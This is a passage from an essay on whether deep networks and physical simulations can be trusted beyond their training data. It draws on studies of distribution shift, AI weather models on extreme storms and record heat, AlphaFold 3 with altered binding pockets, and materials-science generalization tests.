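The idea that a network has learned a mechanism gives a definite prediction only if someone knows what the mechanism is. Researchers know it for the small network that learned clock arithmetic, but such cases are rare. Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that scientists who train an ordinary deep network typically do not know whether it contains an explanation of what it predicts.

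Freeborn expects patches to be common because a flexible network can fit its data with many unrelated pieces, and gradient descent often finds pieces that work locally before it finds a general rule. Once the loss is low, further training does little to replace those pieces.

Measuring the error in each patch takes a lot of data. Suppose a network has 50 patches, and a tester wants to know the error rate in each to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all 50 results at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the tester needs about 1,520 cases from each patch, or 76,000 in total. A test of 10,000 cases, spread evenly, would leave a margin of about 14 points in each patch. The tester would also have to know where the patches are, which usually nobody knows.

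### How much credit do simulations earn?

Climate scientists routinely use simulations outside the conditions used to tune them, because they want to predict a world with much more carbon dioxide than the one in their records. They usually justify this by pointing to the equations for the motion of air and the flow of heat, which have passed many tests unrelated to the climate record.

Some critics think simulations get too much credit. In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in the journal *Science* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. Such systems are open to influences the model leaves out, and different models can give the same output, so a match with observations only partly supports a model. The philosopher Wendy Parker recommends asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true.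 A model might be good enough to predict the planet's average temperature but not the rainfall in one valley.

A simple example shows which part of the credit is due to the equations. Suppose warming equals a sensitivity multiplied by net heating, which is the heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from airborne particles. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model | Sensitivity | Particle cooling | Past warming (gas heating of 3) | Future warming (gas heating of 6) |
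|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 degrees | 2.7 degrees |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 degrees | 3.6 degrees |

Both models match the past exactly but disagree about the future. The equation still limits what they can predict. As long as the sensitivity is positive, more heating from gases means more warming, and no choice of parameters can produce a sudden ice age. The cubic fitted to the pressure readings was not limited in this way.

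If the equation is right, a simulation deserves some trust outside its calibration range, but less than a close match with the record might suggest. The equation supports the general direction of the prediction, but the exact figure depends on the tuned parameters, which are supported only by the record and any separate measurements of clouds and particles.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

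Defenders of the deflationary view often use two arguments that conflict. One is that networks and simulations are both fitted models and differ only in degree. The other is Pearl's, which implies that a simulation with sound equations differs in kind from a network fitted to passively collected data.

Which argument someone accepts affects how far they should trust each type of model. Someone who says that a network is just a simulation with more parameters has no general reason to trust simulations further outside the range of their data than networks. If both are only fitted, either both deserve some trust there or neither does. Someone who relies on Pearl has a reason to trust simulations further, but cannot also say that all fitted models are alike. The failures of tuned simulations would then be weaker evidence about networks, and vice versa.

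Several philosophers have argued that deep learning differs in kind from computer simulation. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes Boge as writing that a computer simulation begins with "a conceptualization of the target", whereas deep learning begins with "a conceptualization of data". Boon likewise holds that machine learning doesn't need a theory, mechanism or law as input. Beisbart gives the example of weather networks that researchers built with almost no scientific knowledge about the weather.

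The contrast holds for such networks, but it doesn't separate all networks from all simulations. Freeborn's model of Mars had an elliptical orbit built in, and engineers also build physical laws into some networks. Climate models depend partly on fitting. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction learns more by asking which parts of the model it depends on, and whether anything besides the fit supports those parts, than by asking whether the model was fitted.

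### Is machine learning free of theory?

Andrews objects to the contrast for another reason, arguing that machine learning is no freer of theory than the rest of science and that believing it could be leads to bad research. Learning from data is a form of induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and philosophers since David Hume have recognised that observations alone never justify it. Even counting two events as examples of the same thing requires a prior idea of what makes them the same.

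Andrews also cites the *no free lunch* theorems, a related mathematical result. Suppose a learner has the answers for six of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no inputs. The two missing answers could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average across these four possibilities. It can beat chance only if some possibilities are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours those.

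Andrews's main example of good practice is AlphaFold2, where biological theory influenced the data, the design and the training target. Its developers gave it tables of related proteins, because parts of a protein that tend to change together during evolution may touch when the protein folds. They also designed the network around the geometry of proteins and penalized impossible chemical bonds in the loss.

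The example of bad practice comes from studies of which genes are active in single cells. Researchers often compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional plot, and some have promoted the method as free of human bias. When the computational biologists Chari and Pachter tried it on a shape whose structure they already knew, the plot obscured that structure and introduced groups that were not in it. Researchers who treat such groups as discoveries rely on assumptions about which distances the method preserves, whether or not they have examined those assumptions.

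Andrews is right that no learner works without assumptions, which counts against calling a network a neutral summary of its data. That doesn't mean all assumptions support predictions equally far from the data. A preference for smooth curves and the law of conservation of energy are both assumptions, but only the law has passed independent tests under a huge range of conditions. So networks and simulations both contain theory, but they may still differ greatly in how well people have tested it.

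### When test scores do carry over

Miller and colleagues found that a model's test score is often a very good guide to its accuracy on data from a different source. The expectation that trust ends with the sampled conditions suggests it should be a poor one. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines to large neural networks, and tested them on data from the original source and a different one. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. In many cases the models lay almost exactly on a straight line.

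| Training data | New test | Variation a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Test photographs with artificial fog | 99.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 99.6% |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Worst-scoring region in images from 2016 to 2018 | 98.4% |
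| CIFAR-10 photographs | Test photographs with plain random noise | 44% |

Models whose scores fall on a line can still lose accuracy on the new test. If the line passes through 50% on both tests and has a slope of 0.7, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on the original test score about 82%, 88% and 95% on the new one. They keep their order, and anyone who knows the line can predict how much accuracy a fourth model will lose. But drawing the line requires testing several models on correctly labelled cases from the new conditions, so a good score on the original test alone isn't enough to predict the drop.

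The older methods lay on the same line as the deep networks. This is good evidence that the two differ only in degree, at least in how they respond to such changes. It also means that a fitted function's accuracy can still be predictable after conditions change.

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their simplified theory, each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and the new conditions move the clouds closer together, spread them out and shift them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with whatever a given model relies on, so all the models lose accuracy in the same regular way. This explanation holds only if the direction is unrelated to the models. If someone chooses it after studying them, the line can disappear. The chess program chose positions this way, looking for ones where a network would make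 an illegal move.

### Lines that break or reverse

A change can also expose a model's weakness by accident. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently. Models with the same test score apparently relied on different features, and the score could not show which models would still work at the new hospital.

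Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, on some real data sets, models with better ordinary test scores tend to do worse under new conditions. Developers who always keep the model with the best ordinary test score will then miss the models that handle new conditions best. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

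One model can also score higher than another on both an original test and a new one, yet be less accurate on the group that contains most of the new patients. Suppose model A scores 90% on the original test and model B scores 95%. At a new hospital, A is correct for 80% of the patients in a large group and 60% in a small one, while B is correct for 78% and 80%. If the large group makes up three quarters of the patients, B scores 78.5% overall and A scores 75%.

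In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. But in a selected group of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on these. For example, they did worse for patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

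The researchers searched for images that would give a negative correlation, so the result looks less surprising than it is. They guarded against chance by selecting the images with one set of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random groups of images showed strong positive correlations, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only weak ones. The result is therefore convincing evidence of hidden failures, but a hospital could not have used this method in advance, because it requires knowing the correct diagnosis for every new image. The groups also varied a lot in size. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the group that Salaudeen and colleagues found made up only 6% of the new images.

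*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) explains why the straight lines are so common. Most of the standard tests leave misleading associations in place, so a model that relies on those associations loses little accuracy. When the new data change the associations enough to reveal that reliance, the line disappears. The lines are therefore good evidence that scores carry over under many kinds of diversity shift, but weak evidence about correlation shift. This fits what we would expect from Pearl's argument about models trained on associations, and it also fits the expectation of patches.

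Researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require correct labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a straight line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer does too, with the same slope. Users can therefore estimate accuracy by measuring agreement on unlabelled cases. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement usually doesn't either, which is a useful warning. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contained a misleading association, agreement was higher than the line between the accuracies would suggest. Networks that share a mistake also agree with one another, so the estimate can be too optimistic when people most need a warning.

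### Observations that would separate the positions

Researchers could test these views by choosing a measure of distance from the training data in advance and recording how errors change with it. A steady rise in errors would support the view that trust ends with the sampled conditions, as Bonnasse-Gahot's results for small image classifiers do. Accuracy that holds up to a limit researchers had already worked out from the network's mechanism would support the view that trust extends as far as the mechanism does. Sharp changes that neither distance nor a known mechanism explains would suggest that the network is reliable only in patches. The answer could easily differ between networks.

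Researchers can also reverse an association while leaving the real mechanism alone, as Khanzadeh and colleagues did by changing digits independently of their colour. A network that has learned the mechanism should give the same answers as before. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change associations in this way.

Researchers can also train several networks to the same test score and compare them under new conditions. If their accuracies vary widely, as they did at the new hospital, the networks can't all have learned the same mechanism. If all of them do well, they may have learned the same mechanism, or they may share a shortcut that still works under those conditions.

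A network can even succeed under new conditions by giving nearly the same answer every time. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies a type of network for data in tables and proves that, under certain assumptions, its predictions far from the training data approach a single constant answer. Its accuracy there is the share of cases for which that answer is right. In data about incomes, always answering "low income" worked well for women because fewer of them had high incomes. In data about forests, a constant answer did badly because the new region contained different types of tree. Testers should therefore check that a network beats the best constant answer before they conclude that it has learned a mechanism.

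The most demanding experiment is to examine a network's internals, predict where it will fail, and then test it, as Singh and colleagues did on a small scale for Othello. If such predictions were reliably better than predictions from distance alone, researchers would have a good reason to trust a network under conditions they had not tested. Without such predictions, they have to test the network under each new set of conditions.

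Those tests also need to be large enough. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) checked whether AI agents that do very well on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, would also do well on papers from a different mix of fields. The five best agents had statistically indistinguishable scores on the new papers, and the researchers concluded that the high performance carried over. But the new test had only 19 tasks, which gives a Hoeffding margin of about 31 points. Even an agent that solved all 19 might still fail about 15% of similar tasks.

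## How have learned scientific models done outside the conditions they were tested in?

Weather forecasting offers the best comparison between learned models and tuned simulations, because forecasters run both every day and soon find out which was right. A conventional simulation starts from the present state of the atmosphere and calculates the weather for the coming days from the equations of motion, with the same kinds of approximation as a climate model. Many researchers treat the simulation run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the benchmark to beat.

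Learned weather models predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead without solving the equations of atmospheric physics, then use each prediction as the input for the next. Most were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They do very well on ordinary scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Those measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test, so rare events hardly affect them.

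A failure by a specialised network for weather, proteins or materials is weak evidence about general language models, which train on far more varied data, including textbooks that explain the physics. The advantage of the specialised networks is that researchers can compare them with a simulation or with known physics.

### Removing the strongest storms

Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) created artificial gray swans by removing the strongest storms from the training data of a network called FourCastNet.

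The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed every training example in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. They tested the network on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals, so the tropical storms left in training were at most 25 hectopascals below normal, while the test storms were at least 43 below.

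For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on all the data, and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. Both versions forecast the test storms fairly well, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure of the version trained without strong storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the two comparison versions fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for the full five days. When the researchers started that version's forecasts from storms that were already very strong, it predicted that they would weaken towards the strengths in its training data.

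The model's ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. It did as well as the other models on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. People who trust a network only under conditions covered by its data would expect this result.

The sampled conditions are harder to define, because the training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics. These low pressures did not help the network. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water condenses. Pressure and wind are also related differently in the two kinds of storm.

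Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped the network forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues trained further versions, each without strong storms from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and tested each version on the ocean whose strong storms it had not seen. For many storms, these versions forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, the version tested there did about as well as the network trained on all the storms in 3 of 13 cases. So the network could apply what it had learned to a new place if the storms worked in the same way. Measuring distance from the training data by pressure alone, or by location alone, would have led to the wrong predictions about its performance.

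The researchers also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind around a cyclone approximately satisfies

V²/r + fV = gs

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The slope s is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At a latitude of 20 degrees and 100 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 40 metres per second requires a rise of 1.8 metres per kilometre. If a forecast showed a rise of only 1 metre per kilometre, its wind should be about 29 metres per second.

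The storms in ERA5 kept this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had trained on all the data. The fully trained network could therefore forecast how strong a storm would become without having learned one of the main laws that govern storms. This fits Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding, and it is a reason not to infer from a good forecast that a network has learned the mechanism.

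FourCastNet is an early model, which the researchers chose partly because training it 25 times took little compute. Newer networks do better on cyclones in some respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with ECMWF's simulation on 178 cyclones. For 2025, a network called FGN forecast location better than the simulation for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. FGN's peak winds were too weak, while the simulation's were closer to the reference. After an adjustment for this weakness, though, the networks tested on 2025 storms reproduced the usual relation between wind and pressure. Strong storms had not been removed from these networks' training data, so the results don't establish whether they could extrapolate where FourCastNet failed.

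*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the network Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than simulations overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real records instead of withholding data. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring places often broke records in the same heatwave, so there were far fewer separate events.

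Across all days, GraphCast and another network, FuXi, forecast temperature better than ECMWF's simulation. On the records, the simulation beat all the networks at nearly every forecast range. The networks forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The networks' forecasts stayed too close to their training data, unlike the cubic curve in the pot example, which went wildly wrong outside its data.

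Judging forecasts only on record-breaking days can favor a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where both the simulation and GraphCast forecast a record, and the simulation still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 34 degrees and a 30% chance of 40, and the old record is 38. The average is 35.8, so even a perfectly trained network would never forecast a record on such days, although a record would be set on 30% of them. A single run of a simulation gives one of the possible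 outcomes, so it can forecast the 40 degrees that would break the record.

This explains why the networks forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors when records occurred. A network that forecasts the average outcome is 4.2 degrees too low on every day that reaches 40. A simulation that gave 40 on 30% of those days and 34 on the others would also be 4.2 degrees too low on average. To do better, the simulation would need better information or a tendency to forecast too much heat. The simulation's advantage was also largest at short range, when there is usually the least uncertainty to average over. So Zhang and colleagues probably found a real weakness in those networks.

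This weakness may not apply to learned models in general. Wessel and colleagues tested two newer networks, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 (which is based on FGN), on record heat in 2022. Both networks produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes, which the researchers compared with ECMWF's own ensemble of 50 simulations.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Actual records for each one forecast |
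|---|---|---|
| ECMWF simulation | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF simulation with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The last column is for forecasts three days ahead, and a perfect ensemble would score 1. The networks also did better on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the simulation's.

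The size of the networks' advantage depends on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast, which contained 795,818 record cases. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the networks no longer did consistently better than the simulation. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. There, 62 to 63% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the simulation's ensemble, while 50 to 52% were hotter than every forecast from the networks. The networks' advantage is therefore real but smaller than the table suggests.

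Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather and still conclude that simulations generally do better than networks on record-breaking events. But almost all their evidence on these events came from networks that give a single forecast. For heat, the newer comparison is a better guide to current models, although it covers only one year, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not settle how well networks extrapolate.

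### When the simulation fails

The same results show that the simulation also underpredicted record heat, even though its equations apply then as much as on any other day. For about two fifths of the records, every forecast in its ensemble was too cool. It underpredicted rarer events more. For temperatures exceeded on only one day in ten, 1.14 events occurred for each one forecast, compared with 1.48 for records.

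Temperature near the ground depends heavily on the simulation's approximations of processes such as how air mixes close to the surface at night. Sound equations of motion could not make up for errors in these approximations, as was also the case for the warming predicted by the Max Planck team's climate model.

Ordinary curve fitting repaired much of the damage. The statistical correction in the table takes the average m of the simulations and replaces it with

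a + bm + a seasonal term

with the numbers fitted by least squares, separately for each place and forecast range. It also widens or narrows the spread of the ensemble. Wessel and colleagues fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and it greatly reduced the number of missed records in 2022. It went too far in the other direction, however, and forecast more records than occurred. It also remained less accurate than the networks on the Brier score.

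Simulations and networks can also fail in different ways on the same event. In December 2022, a cold front on the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 degrees Celsius in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which networks predicted the front's arrival better three to four days ahead than simulations, which moved the front too slowly. But the networks blurred the sudden drop in temperature, which high-resolution simulations showed more sharply. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would have helped with the timing but not with this front's unusual features.

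Combining learned models with simulations often works better than using either alone. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a detailed regional simulation gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when it used Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecasts, compared with 3 days when it used those from another simulation.

### Rain beyond the local record

GraphCast's forecast of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is the best-known success of a learned model in predicting weather more extreme than its training data contained for that area. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that 144 millimetres fell at the city's airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value for that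 area in GraphCast's training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphCast forecast 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead. The five-day forecast from FuXi, another learned model, stayed below 33.

The training data contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so GraphCast may not have needed to extrapolate from weaker storms. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms *translocation*, and FourCastNet did it between oceans. The researchers also examined five of the heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 millimetres of rain, and found that GraphCast forecast too little.

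The evidence for translocation is weaker here than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have taken too much computing power. The researchers instead traced which inputs affected its forecast for Dubai, and found that these inputs stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This makes it plausible that GraphCast learned from distant storms, but doesn't prove it. ECMWF's simulation also forecast the storm fairly accurately, so the case doesn't show that networks forecast better than simulations.

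The same explanation could apply to many of the heat records that networks forecast well. London broke its temperature record in July 2022, but temperatures that high would have been ordinary in a hotter country. A network's training data can include many temperatures that high from other places, even if it includes none from London.

A more direct success comes from a rainfall model called StormGen. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on storms in southeast Texas and withheld the 96 examples with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. For each withheld storm, they gave the model the first hours of rain and had it generate 32 complete storms. Typically, about 11 of the 32 came within a factor of 1.25 of the real storm in both duration and peak intensity.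 This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more extreme.

StormGen produced realistic storms beyond the limit of its training data, which FourCastNet could not do. But its task was easier, because its instructions called for an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict from the weather that a storm would become extreme. StormGen's 64 versions of Harvey lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours of recorded rain. That range is useful to engineers testing flood defences, but a forecaster would need to know which version to expect.

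### Drug molecules in altered proteins

In biology, researchers can alter a molecule and use known chemistry to predict what should happen. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, predicts the shapes of a protein and a smaller molecule together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 places the small molecule correctly in over 93% of test cases when told where the pocket is, compared with about 60% for a standard physics-based program.

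Masters and colleagues tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks would change if a molecule no longer fitted its protein. They began with ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and CDK2, a human protein that binds it. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the protein's binding pocket help hold it in place. The researchers made three different changes to the 11 amino acids (the units of a protein) that touch ATP. They also ran a physical simulation to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay in each altered pocket.

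| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Time bound in simulation | Networks' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four place ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep it there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | Two keep it fully inside, the others shift it but leave it near the pocket |
| Amino acids with very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP stays in the original site |

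The glycine result is weak evidence against the networks, because the simulation also left ATP in the pocket for much of the time. The other two results are much stronger evidence, because the pocket was full or chemically hostile and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Three of the four networks also kept a drug-like molecule in place in a protein called MEK1 that was not in their training data.

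The researchers then altered the pockets of 285 proteins and repeated the test with AlphaFold 3. Among its high-confidence predictions, it had placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put the molecule in the old position in 42 to 52% of cases. It therefore responded to some of the changes, but its confidence was a poor indicator of which predictions were still correct.

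The networks' input may explain part of the failure. Most of them search for related proteins and known structures to use as additional input. Changing 11 amino acids leaves most of a protein unchanged, so the search probably returns the same relatives, and much of the input stays the same. In nature, related proteins usually have similar pockets, so relying on them works well until someone alters only the pocket. This is a correlation shift, and from Pearl's argument we would expect a network to fail this way if it had learned the association and not the forces that hold the molecule.

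The networks did somewhat better when the researchers altered the small molecule instead of the pocket. The researchers added up to six small chemical groups to glucose, which should gradually stop it from binding. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of the pocket gradually, while another network, Chai-1, moved it out completely after the first addition. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their own simulation the glucose with one addition stayed bound 81% of the time and became mostly unbound only after the second. Chai-1 was therefore probably too sensitive to this change to the glucose, and not sensitive enough to changes in the pocket.

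Other comparisons suggest that similarity to the training data matters for unaltered molecules too. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that four such networks were more accurate on cases that more closely resembled their training examples. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tested how well a network called Boltz-2 could pick out the molecules that bind to a given protein. Boltz-2 did about as well as a computationally intensive physical calculation for one protein but worse than a simple docking program for another, and it tended to do better when the binding molecules resembled ones in its training data.

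Imperfect predicted structures can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold2's structures looked worse than experimental ones when researchers checked them against molecules already known to bind. But when researchers searched for new binding molecules, the two kinds of structure led to similar numbers of them, of similar quality. A separate physics-based program tested whether each molecule would fit, so the network did not have to get the forces right itself.

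### How new is a new material?

Tests of out-of-distribution generalization can also be easier than they seem. Researchers who train models to predict the properties of materials often test them on a category of materials left out of the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined tests that left out all materials containing a particular element, all those containing elements from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or all those with a particular type of crystal structure. Many of these tests required only interpolation, because the training data already covered the region of the models' internal representations where the left-out materials lay.

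This is unsurprising because selenium is directly below sulphur in the periodic table and forms many similar compounds. A model that has never trained on selenium can still be close to the right answer if it represents selenium compounds much like sulphur compounds. Finding that similarity is a real achievement, but it is little evidence that the model would cope with a material unlike any it had trained on. Success on such a test is also what we would expect if the model can be trusted only within the sampled conditions, provided that we define those conditions by how the model represents materials rather than by which elements they contain.

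Researchers take a risk when they use a network's own representation to decide whether a case is familiar, because the representation may be wrong. If a protein network represents a protein with a ruined binding pocket almost exactly like the original, the altered protein will appear to lie well within the training data, and the prediction will still be false. They therefore also need an independent check, such as a physical simulation or an experiment.
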